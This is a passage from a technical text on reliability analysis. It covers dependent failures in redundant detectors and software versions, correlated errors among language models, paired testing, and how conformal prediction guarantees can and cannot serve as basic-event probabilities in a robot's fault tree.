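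Fog could do the same to the robot. Suppose 5 percent of encounters happen in fog, where each detector misses 10 percent of people, and neither detector misses anyone in clear air. Each detector then misses 5 people in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both detectors miss the person with probability 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, which is 20 times the product of their overall miss rates.

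Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods. Each method A and B now has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair is then more reliable than if their failures were independent. For example, if the camera missed people only in the dark, the lidar missed them only in heavy dust, and the two conditions never coincided, the detectors would never miss the same person. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely, but adds that the Eckhardt and Lee result is then the worst case.

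This is the theoretical case for pairing a camera with a lidar instead of a second camera, but it doesn't provide a number. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring θ(x) for even one input would take many separately written programs.

Partial knowledge of the difficulties can still help. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a system with one hardware channel and one software channel. If the analyst knows how the hardware's difficulty varies, they need only the software's overall failure probability to set a useful upper limit on the probability that both fail. Suppose the robot's camera misses 10 percent of people in the dark and nobody in daylight, while the maker knows only that the lidar misses 5 people in 1,000 overall. In the worst case, all the lidar's misses happen in the dark. If only darkness connects the two sensors' failures, the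 probability that both miss a person is at most 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, a tenth of the Fréchet limit.

### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment on this question in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs.

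The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and also suggest that compilers and tests may tend to catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

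They limited their conclusion to this one application and didn't claim that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs that took a majority vote failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 language models in five agent systems, and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have been expected on about 115.

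Using different programming languages did little to stop programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half the total for all 48. The worst groups of three failed 419 times. Voting worked well when one program made an unusual mistake, but poorly when many programs made the same one.

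### Camera and lidar detectors

The closest published evidence to the robot example comes from road vehicles. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same driving scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Both detectors are neural networks. The shares they report determine the miss rates and the correlation:

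| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The two detectors' misses are clearly dependent, although the sensors work on different physical principles. Distance explains some of the dependence, since far objects are hard for both to detect. It can't explain all of it, because the misses are positively correlated at every range, including within 10 metres.

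These miss rates are far higher than any robot maker would accept. They include distant and hidden objects, and a detection counted only if its box overlapped the labelled one by a set amount, so a camera that saw a pedestrian but misjudged the distance could score a miss. At these rates, dependence raises the share of pedestrians that both detectors miss by only about a quarter, but the same correlation would matter far more at the robot's much lower miss rates. If r were 0.16 for the robot's two detectors, as it was for the objects within 10 metres, both would miss the person about 8 times in 10,000, or 33 times as often as if they failed independently. Nobody has shown that r stays the same as detectors improve, so this figure indicates only how large the effect might be.

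Other shared causes lie outside the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under some weather and lighting effects, such as low sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. It warns that this assumption may not hold for calibration faults, which make a sensor report objects in the wrong place while it still seems healthy, or for software faults that delay or corrupt data before the system combines them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly says that using sensors based on different physical principles can often minimise shared influences but not eliminate them.

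### Language models

Developers also use redundancy with language models, by having one model check another or by having several vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

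Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get a diverse pair.

These percentages apply only when both models are wrong, and don't measure how often that happens. In a fault tree, they apply to a hazard such as "both models give the same wrong answer, so nobody notices". If each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, the undetected error rate is 0.6 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if they picked wrong answers at random. The rate would be higher still if the models tend to be wrong on the same questions.

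*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides some evidence of that second kind of dependence. All 15 models in the study were wrong on the same 1.6 percent of questions, though mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these. If the models had equal error rates and failed independently, each would have to be wrong about 76 percent of the time for all 15 to fail together that often. The best model was wrong only 9.5 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was wrong 15.7 percent of the time, which the study attributes to shared misconceptions, since models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model may be due to weaker models outvoting it.

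### Separate tests and paired tests

The maker can't settle the matter by testing each detector separately, even on many more people. An encounter has four possible outcomes: both detectors miss the person, only the camera does, only the lidar does, or neither does. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three are free to vary. Separate tests measure only two quantities, the miss rate of each detector, and those two rates are compatible with every r in the possible range.

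Troffaes and Coolen show what this means for Walley's set of priors. Suppose the testers saw n_A failures in N_A tests of one component and n_B in N_B tests of the other, never tested both together, and don't assume independence. The probability that both fail next time then lies between

0 and (n_A + n_B + s)/(N_A + N_B + s),

where s is again the weight of the prior. For the robot's detectors, with s = 1, this is 0 to 0.0055. If the maker ran a million tests of each and found the same miss rates, the interval would still be 0 to 0.005.

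The upper end is roughly an average of the two failure rates, so it can be higher than the Fréchet limit, which is the smaller of the two. This is because Troffaes and Coolen also allow for biased selection of the tests. For example, someone might have tested one component only when the other was working, to make its record look better.

The remedy is to run both detectors on the same people and count the double misses. "Both detectors miss the person" then becomes a single basic event D, and the tree shrinks to

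T = B or D.

The tree no longer has an AND gate, so it needs no assumption about how the detectors' misses are related. If 1,000 paired tests produce no double miss, Clopper and Pearson's formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0030 for P(D). If the brake also has no failures in 3,000 trials, Buehler's limit for the whole robot is 0.0030 too, because the component with the fewest tests determines the limit when nothing has failed. That is three times the 0.0010 that Buehler's method gave under independence, but less than a quarter of the 0.013 for unknown dependence.

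Paired tests need a reliable way of knowing that a person was there. If both detectors miss the person, the robot's own records won't show it. The maker therefore has to stage the encounters or pay people to label recordings.

Old test records often don't help, because the testers were interested in one component at a time. Budnitz and colleagues looked for data on joint failures in decades of earthquake tests of nuclear equipment and found very little. Many of the tests involved only one item, and often the shaking wasn't strong enough to break it.

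A thousand paired tests without a double miss are only weak evidence that two detectors fail independently. They put the double-miss probability below about 0.0030 with 95 percent confidence. If each detector misses 5 people in 1,000, that bound still allows a correlation of up to 0.6 between their misses. To lower the bound to 0.000025, the value under independence, the maker would need about 120,000 paired tests without a double miss. Two independent detectors would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving that, because on average they would both miss 3 of the 120,000 people.

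Independence becomes harder to test as components become more reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion runs, which is too rare for any practical test to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

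## Can a conformal guarantee serve as a basic event probability?

The limits on P(T) so far are based on failure counts from tests. For a detector with a conformal guarantee, the nominal miscoverage rate α might be used instead. Suppose the developer calibrated the camera detector only on images of people, so every miscoverage is a missed person.

The marginal guarantee limits only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets to α. The installed camera's threshold comes from just one calibration set, and the P(C) that the tree requires is the share of people the camera misses at that threshold.

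### How far the miss rate varies between calibration sets

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how large this variation is for split conformal prediction. The result assumes that the calibration examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. If the scores are also continuous, so that no two are equal, the distribution of the miss rate is known exactly.

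The reasoning is close to the thought experiment behind the c-box. Each person the robot might meet can be given a number equal to the share of people with higher scores. People who are hard for the camera to recognise get numbers near 0. For a randomly chosen person, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The threshold is the score of one calibration example, and the camera misses exactly the people who score above it. Its miss rate is therefore that example's number. Counting down from the highest score, the threshold is in position *l*, where *l* is α(n + 1) rounded down. The miss rate is thus the *l*-th smallest of n random numbers, and its distribution is

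Beta(*l*, n + 1 − *l*).

The mean is *l*/(n + 1), which is at most α. This bound is the marginal guarantee. The upper percentiles of the same distribution give calibration-conditional guarantees.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the miss rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution with mean 0.01 and 95th percentile 0.0157. So 5 percent of calibration sets give a threshold at which the camera misses more than 15.7 people in 1,000, and about 46 percent give one at which it misses more than the nominal 10.

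More calibration data brings the bound closer to the nominal rate. For α = 0.01:

| Calibration examples | Threshold, counted from the highest score | 95% bound on the miss rate | Threshold that keeps this bound at 0.01 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1st | 0.030 | none |
| 999 | 10th | 0.0157 | 5th |
| 9,999 | 100th | 0.0117 | 84th |

The last column shows how a developer can claim a miss rate of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. With 999 examples, the developer must move the threshold to the fifth-highest score, which lowers the nominal rate to 0.005 and the bound to 0.0091. The robot then brakes more often for things that aren't people. With fewer than 299 examples, no threshold taken from the calibration scores supports the claim, whereas 99 are enough for the marginal guarantee.

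Vovk also gives a simpler formula for the bound. If δ is the allowed chance of error, it is

α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to error rates of any size but is very loose for small ones. In the case with 999 examples, it gives 0.049, three times the exact value. An analyst who wants a basic event probability should use the beta percentile.

Vovk randomly split 4,601 emails in eight ways, each time using 999 to calibrate a spam filter with a nominal error rate of 5 percent and 1,000 to test it. The observed error rates varied from 4.1 to 7.7 percent. The beta distribution puts 90 percent of true error rates between 3.9 and 6.2 percent, and test sets of 1,000 add some noise. Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025), in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction*, note that the share of test points missed can fluctuate strongly around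 its average. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, gives new arguments that split methods nevertheless come near their nominal coverage with high probability.

The beta distribution applies only to split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) finds that some other conformal methods can't guarantee anything similar without further assumptions.

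### Nine misses in 999 trials

This beta distribution appeared earlier as the right edge of the c-box. For k failures in n trials, that edge is Beta(k + 1, n − k), which becomes Beta(*l*, n + 1 − *l*) when k = *l* − 1. The 95 percent bound of 0.0157 is therefore the Clopper-Pearson bound for 9 misses in 999 trials, where 9 is the number of calibration examples that score above the tenth-highest score.

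The marginal guarantee also has a counterpart in the c-box's prediction for the next trial. Ferson and colleagues find that, after k failures in n trials, the probability that the next trial fails lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). For 9 misses in 999 trials, that is 0.009 to 0.010, and the upper end is the nominal rate α.

The two procedures share these numbers but differ in what is random. In an ordinary test, the component has a fixed failure probability, and the number of failures varies from test to test, so the bound also varies. In conformal calibration, the developer fixes the number of misses in advance and sets the threshold so that the calibration set contains exactly that many. The bound is known before anyone collects data, but the detector's true miss rate varies from one calibration set to the next. The beta distribution describes how the miss rate actually varies,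 so it needs no prior. It is also a single curve, whereas the c-box needs two.

Normally, someone who adjusts a detector on the test data can't use the same data to bound its miss rate. Conformal calibration is an exception, but only if the developer chooses *l* without looking at the scores. Suppose a developer calibrates on five separate sets of 999 people and keeps the threshold that causes the fewest false alarms. That threshold also has the highest miss rate of the five, and this rate has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of exceeding 0.0157.

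Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, showed the same kind of error with a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg. They computed a performance bound for each of 20 plans and picked the plan with the best bound. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen plan's bound was wrong more often than its stated confidence allowed. Correcting for the number of plans solved the problem.

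### Conformal detectors in the robot's tree

Suppose the maker calibrates each of the robot's detectors on its own 1,000 people with α = 0.005. Then *l* = 5, and each miss rate follows Beta(5, 996), with a mean of 0.0050 and a 95th percentile of 0.0091. The 95th percentile is slightly better than the 0.0105 from the ordinary test, because the calibration allows 4 misses and the test found 5.

If the two detectors miss people independently, Monte Carlo propagation gives a double-miss probability below 0.000057 in 95 percent of repeated calibrations. This percentile doesn't depend on c-box theory, because both miss rates vary across calibrations according to the distributions the simulation samples from. The brake still needs its c-box, because its failure probability is fixed and unknown.

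For some purposes, α alone is enough. P(T) is linear in each basic event's probability, so if the detectors fail independently and have separate calibration sets, entering α for each gives a limit on P(T) averaged over calibrations. A regulator that oversees many manufacturers, each with its own calibration data, might care about this average. The buyer of one robot gets only one threshold, so an average over possible thresholds is of no use to them.

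The average also understates the probability of a double miss if two detectors share a threshold. Suppose the robot had two cameras of the same model that shared one calibration. If the calibration set was too easy, both cameras would miss too many people. This estimate dependence raises the average probability of a double miss by a factor of about (*l* + 1)/*l*, which is 1.2 for *l* = 5 and 2 for *l* = 1.

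The maker still needs to know whether the detectors miss the same people. But if it has recordings of the same 1,000 people from both sensors, it can calibrate the pair as one component. It puts the two detectors' scores on a common scale, takes the lower score for each person, and uses these 1,000 scores to set one threshold. Both detectors miss a person only if the lower score is above the threshold, so miscoverage is now a double miss. If the threshold is the highest of the 1,000 scores, the double-miss probability has a 95 percent bound of 0.0030, whatever the dependence between the detectors. A paired test of 1,000 people gave the same bound, but only if no double miss occurred. With calibration, the maker knows the bound in advance, but the threshold may cause too many false alarms.

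### Scores that only record pass or fail

The match with the beta distribution is exact only when the scores are continuous. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) consider a score that takes only two values, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This is the natural score for certifying an existing component, such as the robot's brake. They conclude that with this score, the conformal guarantee gives no valid bound on the component's failure probability.

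The example has two calibration trials, and the conformal method predicts the result of a third. With a nominal miscoverage of 2/3, the prediction set contains both "success" and "failure" if both calibration trials failed, and "success" alone otherwise. Vovk's theorem implies here that, for any level E, the miscoverage is at most E with probability at least E². For E = 0.9, the confidence is 81 percent.

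Now let the component's true failure probability be 0.95:

| Calibration trials | How often this happens | Prediction set | Miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 90.25% | success or failure | 0 |
| At least one succeeds | 9.75% | success | 0.95 |

The miscoverage is at most 0.9 in 90.25 percent of cases, so the theorem is correct. But in all of those cases the set allows any result and therefore can't be wrong. Whenever the set is informative, its miscoverage is above 0.9. Similarly, a tester who sees one success and one failure might conclude, with 81 percent confidence, that the component fails at most 90 percent of the time, but for this component that conclusion is always wrong.

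The error can also be serious with realistic numbers. Suppose a brake fails in 5 percent of uses, and its maker runs 999 pass-fail trials with α = 0.01. About 50 trials fail, so the tenth-highest score is 1 and the prediction set contains both results. The miscoverage is therefore zero, which is below the calibration-conditional bound of 0.0157. An analyst who entered 0.0157 in the fault tree would understate the brake's failure probability by a factor of about three, even though the conformal guarantee holds.

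Coppola and Mazo recommend a binomial confidence interval, such as Clopper and Pearson's, for these problems. They name three papers that used conformal prediction instead, including the one by Vincent and colleagues. None of the criticised authors appears to have published a reply.

In another of the three, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lin and Bansal trained a neural network to find starting positions from which three cars can avoid colliding. They checked the network by simulating 3,684,118 random positions from the region it classified as safe, and 731 turned out to be unsafe. They state that the safe share of the region follows a beta distribution, and conclude with 90 percent confidence that at least 99.979 percent of the region is safe.

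Coppola and Mazo correctly object that Vovk's theorem requires the nominal miscoverage and the bound to be fixed before calibration, while Lin and Bansal derive theirs from the observed 731. The region didn't change with the sample, so its safe share is a single unknown number with no sampling distribution. Lin and Bansal's stated limit is still correct, because their formula for k failures in N trials is the same as Clopper and Pearson's. They had also derived it using a technique called scenario optimisation.

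The failure bound in the paper by Vincent and colleagues is also a Clopper-Pearson bound. Coppola and Mazo dispute a claim in the paper's appendix that the conformal method reduces to the Clopper-Pearson interval when scores are pass or fail.

In the two-trial example, both methods give 0.9 when one trial fails. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound at 81 percent confidence, and it is also too low for a component that fails 95 percent of the time. But Clopper and Pearson's guarantee covers a bound that changes with the data. After two failures the bound is 1, which is as uninformative as a prediction set with both results, but the tester can see that and would enter 1 in the tree. Using the conformal guarantee this way is a mistake because the tester would enter the same preset number whatever the trials showed.

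### When the component acts on the prediction set

The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the robot's camera, because the robot acts on the prediction set, whereas predictions about a brake don't change how often it fails. The robot brakes whenever the set includes "person". If the set includes "person" for every image, the robot never moves and so never hits anyone. The guarantee still holds for the robot's behaviour in that case, though the robot is useless.

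Tied scores can still cause problems for a detector. Suppose the camera's software fails to detect 2 percent of people, and they all get the highest possible score. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.01, about 20 examples have this score, so the tenth-highest score is almost always the maximum. The prediction set then includes "person" for every image, and the robot stands still. If a developer lowers the threshold just enough to get the robot moving, the camera misses at least 2 percent of people, twice the nominal rate. With ties, the beta distribution is only an upper bound on the miss rate, which could be as low as zero. The analyst should enter the miss rate as a p-box whose left edge is at zero, and use it only for the threshold that the calibration produced.

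A conformal bound can serve as a basic event's probability in the fault tree if the component acts on the prediction set and the basic event is miscoverage. If a detector reports only its best guess and the robot ignores the set, the guarantee doesn't apply to the robot's behaviour, and the maker needs to count the detector's misses instead.

### Warning systems

Some warning systems meet both conditions by design. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built one that alerts a driver when another car is about to get too close. A simulator predicts how the traffic will move, and the system uses the prediction to compute a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. The prediction may be wrong, so the cutoff score for issuing an alert has to allow for prediction errors.

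To set the cutoff, Luo and colleagues use the simulator's scores for past situations that became unsafe. With 30 such examples and a target of 5 percent, the system issues no alert only if the new situation looks safer than all 30 did. If the new situation is unsafe, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 31, so the chance that it looks safest is 1/31, or 3.2 percent. The guarantee therefore concerns the probability that an unsafe situation gets no alert, which is the kind of per-demand probability that a fault tree uses.

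An ordinary conformal guarantee wouldn't work as a basic event probability, because it averages over safe and unsafe situations. In Vovk's spam experiment, a filter with a nominal error rate of 5 percent was wrong for 3.6 percent of legitimate emails and 9.1 percent of spam. Calibrating on each class separately brought both rates to about 5 percent.

Luo and colleagues tested the driver alerts on two public driving datasets, mostly with about 50 unsafe examples for calibration, and also built a version for a robot that grasps objects. The miss rates stayed within the guarantee, and in many settings fewer than 1 percent of safe situations caused an alert. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a similar system for test flights that lets the user choose the rate of missed alerts. That system builds on full conformal prediction, which has no separate calibration set,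 so the beta distribution doesn't automatically apply to it.

Luo and colleagues prove a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. With 30 independent calibration examples and no ties, the installed system's miss rate follows a Beta(1, 30) distribution. It exceeds the 5 percent target for 21 percent of calibration sets, and its 95 percent upper bound is 9.5 percent.

They accept this because they think the stronger guarantee needs far more data. By their analysis, the number of unsafe examples required grows as 1/ε for a marginal guarantee with miss rate ε, but as 1/ε² for one that holds with stated confidence. For ε = 0.05, that is about 20 examples against about 600. But the second figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the beta distribution gives a much lower one. If the system warns unless a situation looks safer than every unsafe example, 59 examples are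 enough for a miss rate of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The stronger guarantee therefore needs about three times as much data, not thirty times, and an analyst who wants a number for a fault tree should usually choose it.

Luo and colleagues point out that a driver and a company with a large fleet may value the marginal guarantee differently. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so it matters little to them whether missed alerts come in groups. For the company, several failures at once could be a disaster. Luo and colleagues mainly worry that situations close together in time resemble each other, though they found little correlation between failures in the two datasets. Failures can also come in groups because cars share a cutoff. If every car in the fleet uses a cutoff set by the same 30 examples, the first missed alert is evidence that the cutoff is too low, and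 the probability of missing the next alert rises from 3.2 to 6.3 percent.

In a fault tree for the driver, the hazard requires an unsafe situation and either a missed alert or a driver who doesn't react. Suppose an unsafe situation arises on one trip in 1,000 and drivers fail to react to 10 percent of alerts. If the events are independent, a miss rate of 5 percent gives

0.001 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.00015

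per trip, and a miss rate of 9.5 percent gives 0.00019.

The conformal guarantee covers only one of these three probabilities, and it can make another one worse. A system that sounds all the time never misses an unsafe situation, but drivers will soon ignore it. Luo and colleagues prove that a very small calibration set leads to frequent false alerts in any system that only compares the new score with the old ones. With T unsafe examples and a guaranteed miss rate of ε, such a system must sound an alert in at least 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe situations. With 9 examples and a 5 percent target, that is at least half of them. The analyst therefore has to measure drivers' reactions with the alert system at its calibrated cutoff, because reactions to a quieter system may be much better.

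### Prediction sets as degrees of plausibility

All of these uses pick one value of α and discard the rest of the method's output. The method computes a p-value for every possible answer. To do so, it assumes that the answer is correct and finds the share of the n + 1 examples, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the new one's. The prediction set contains all answers with a p-value above α. As α falls, the set keeps all its answers and may gain more.

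Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin read this nested family as an imprecise probability, specifically a plausibility measure that is "consonant", meaning nested. Each answer's p-value becomes its plausibility, and a group of answers is as plausible as its most plausible member. A fuzzy number has the same nested structure, but here the meaning of the levels can be checked by experiment. If the examples are exchangeable, the true answer gets a plausibility of α or less with probability at most α.

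A plausibility measure also requires at least one answer to have plausibility 1, but conformal p-values don't always meet this requirement. In Vovk's spam experiment, about 1 percent of the prediction sets were empty because neither answer fitted well. An analyst can fix this by raising the plausibility of the most plausible answer to 1. This can only enlarge the prediction sets, so it can't increase the error rate.

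An analyst can use such a stack in further calculations. Suppose the camera estimates that a person is 4 metres away, with conformal intervals of 3.8 to 4.2 metres at 50 percent coverage, 3.4 to 4.6 at 90 percent and 2.5 to 5.5 at 99 percent. If the robot approaches a stationary person at 2 metres per second, dividing these distances by the speed gives intervals for the time to impact, and the 99 percent interval runs from 1.25 to 2.75 seconds. Each interval keeps its coverage, because the time lies in its interval whenever the distance does. A robot that needs 1.25 seconds to stop can treat a collision as having a plausibility of about 0.01.

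When two inputs are uncertain, their error rates can add up, as they do for confidence bounds. Ferson and colleagues note that an analyst can also convert a consonant structure into a p-box, losing some information, and then combine p-boxes by the standard methods.

Here the analyst propagates uncertainty about one answer, such as the distance to the person now in front of the robot. A design-stage fault tree instead requires the share of encounters in which a component fails. The plausibility reading is therefore more useful to software that decides during operation whether to slow down than to an analyst who computes P(T) in advance.

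Valid coverage alone also doesn't make a plausibility the probability that an answer is true. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues that such coverage doesn't justify treating the output as a coherent state of belief, and classifies the errors that result from doing so.

Such an error can be large. Suppose "person" gets a plausibility of 0.004 for an image from the robot's camera. The developer calibrated on images of people, so at most 0.4 percent of images with a person get a value this low. Suppose exactly 0.4 percent do, along with half of the images without a person. If people appear in half of all images, the probability that this one shows a person is 0.8 percent. In a crowded corridor where 99 percent of images contain a person, it is 44 percent. The plausibility is 0.004 in both cases because the calibration used only images of people and so contains no information about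 how often people appear.

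## Does a component's average error rate hold in the situations the tree describes?

The miss rate of the robot's camera is an average over all the people the robot meets, whether it comes from a test or from conformal calibration. Many cut sets need a narrower number, because they join an error to a condition. Suppose the robot has only a camera, and people step out of its way if they can see it coming. A missed person is then in danger only in the dark, so {it is dark, the camera misses the person} is a minimal cut set, with probability

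P(dark and miss) = P(dark) × P(miss given dark).

Suppose 5 percent of encounters happen in the dark and the average miss rate over all encounters is at most a = 1 percent. The probability that an encounter happens in the dark and is missed is 5 percent times the miss rate in the dark. It is an error to use the overall 1 percent instead, which gives 0.0005.

### What the average allows

Since P(miss) is at most a, the Fréchet limit for an AND gate gives

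P(dark and miss) ≤ min(P(dark), a),

and dividing P(dark and miss) ≤ a by P(dark) gives

P(miss given dark) ≤ a/P(dark).

With the numbers above, the camera may miss up to 0.01/0.05 = 20 percent of people in the dark. If it misses 20 percent in the dark and nobody in the light, its average miss rate is exactly 1 percent, so it still meets its guarantee. The cut set then has probability 0.01, which is 20 times the product.

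The Fréchet worst case looked far-fetched for a pressure switch and a relay, but it is much more plausible here because darkness makes people harder to see.

If the condition is rarer than the average error rate a, the component could fail every time the condition occurs. A camera with a 1 percent miss rate could miss every wheelchair user if wheelchair users make up less than 1 percent of the people it records. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the medical example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but could be wrong for everyone under 25.

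The limit is even looser for a single installed camera, because its own miss rate may exceed the nominal one. With 999 calibration examples, the 95 percent bound on the camera's overall miss rate was 1.57 percent, which allows a miss rate of up to 31 percent in the dark.

### Guarantees for every group or every input

A crude remedy, based on the same inequality, is to set a stricter limit on the overall miss rate. If that rate is at most 0.05 percent, no group that makes up at least 5 percent of encounters can have a miss rate above 1 percent. This holds even for groups nobody has thought of. But the stricter limit requires at least 1,999 calibration examples, and the camera will report many more people who aren't there.

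Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if its guarantee must cover every group of that size and hold for any distribution of the data. One of those groups might be the people the camera recognises least reliably.

Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every single input. For numerical predictions from continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that a method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. A finite calibration set doesn't contain the exact image now in front of the camera, so that image could be an exception. To guarantee at most a 1 percent chance of missing a person in each image, a camera would have to report a possible person at least 99 percent of the time, even in an empty corridor.

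### Calibration within groups

A workable guarantee covers a few groups that the analyst names in advance. In Mondrian conformal prediction, the developer sets a separate threshold for each group, using only calibration examples from that group. If the dark calibration examples and a new dark example are exchangeable, the marginal guarantee holds within that group. The average miss rate in the dark is then at most 1 percent, and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 is a correct upper limit on the cut set's probability.

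However, each group now needs its own 99 examples for a nominal miss rate of 1 percent, or 299 for a bound of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the maker records encounters at random and 5 percent are dark, it needs about 2,000 encounters to get 99 dark ones, or about 6,000 to get 299. Staging encounters in the dark takes less effort, but they have to resemble the dark encounters the robot will have in use.

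With too few examples, the threshold defaults to including every answer, so the robot would brake for everything in the dark. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that, with so few examples, any deterministic rule that uses only the group's own data and is valid for every distribution must use this default when all the group's calibration examples are easy. Using data from other groups can avoid this, but it requires an assumption about how the groups are related.

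Small groups also make the guarantee coarse. With 198 dark examples, the highest miss rate the method can allow within the 1 percent target is 1 in 199, or 0.5 percent. With 199 examples, it is 2 in 200, or the full 1 percent.

The miss rate of the installed threshold also varies more in small groups. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the groups had between 32 and 355 calibration points, and the nominal error rate was 10 percent. For independent data without ties, the 95 percent upper bound on the actual error rate would be about 18 percent in the smallest group and under 13 percent in the largest.

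Ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 combinations, so trees with many conditions soon have too little data for each combination. Aldirawi and Guo therefore also consider overlapping groups. The developer calibrates one threshold for dark encounters and another for wet floors, and on a wet floor in the dark the robot brakes if either threshold would make it brake. The guarantee then holds for dark encounters as a whole and for wet floors as a whole, but not for their combination. If a tenth of dark encounters are on wet floors, the miss rate in that tenth could still be 0.01/0.1 = 10 percent, so a cut set that contains both conditions needs its own group.

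The robot must also detect which group it is in. If a light sensor chooses the threshold, the event in the tree should be "the sensor reports darkness", and a sensor fault needs its own basic event.

### Conditions that the system chooses

Some conditions arise from the system's own decisions. Suppose a planner checks ten corridors and sends the robot down any that the camera reports as clear. If there is a person in all ten and the camera misses each with probability 0.01, independently, the chance that at least one looks clear is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. The camera's miss rate is still 1 percent per corridor, but a miss in any of the ten is enough to send the robot towards a person.

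Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, study this problem for optimisation software, which tends to exploit small errors in a learned model. They calibrate separately on acceptable and unacceptable designs, but their guarantee also requires assuming that, among truly acceptable designs, passing the software's check doesn't change how often the prediction set contains the truth. An analyst should be wary of such an assumption when the system searches through many options.

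### CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a learned component's failure rate separately for each situation. A situation is one combination of values for a few context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, so three dimensions with two values each give eight situations. They assume that the component's failure probability is roughly constant within each situation.

They write a contract with two parts for each component. The assumptions are beliefs about which situation the component is in, and the guarantees are beliefs about how reliably it works in each situation. Evidence for these beliefs can come from tests or from "shadow mode", in which the component runs in the field but its outputs don't affect the system.

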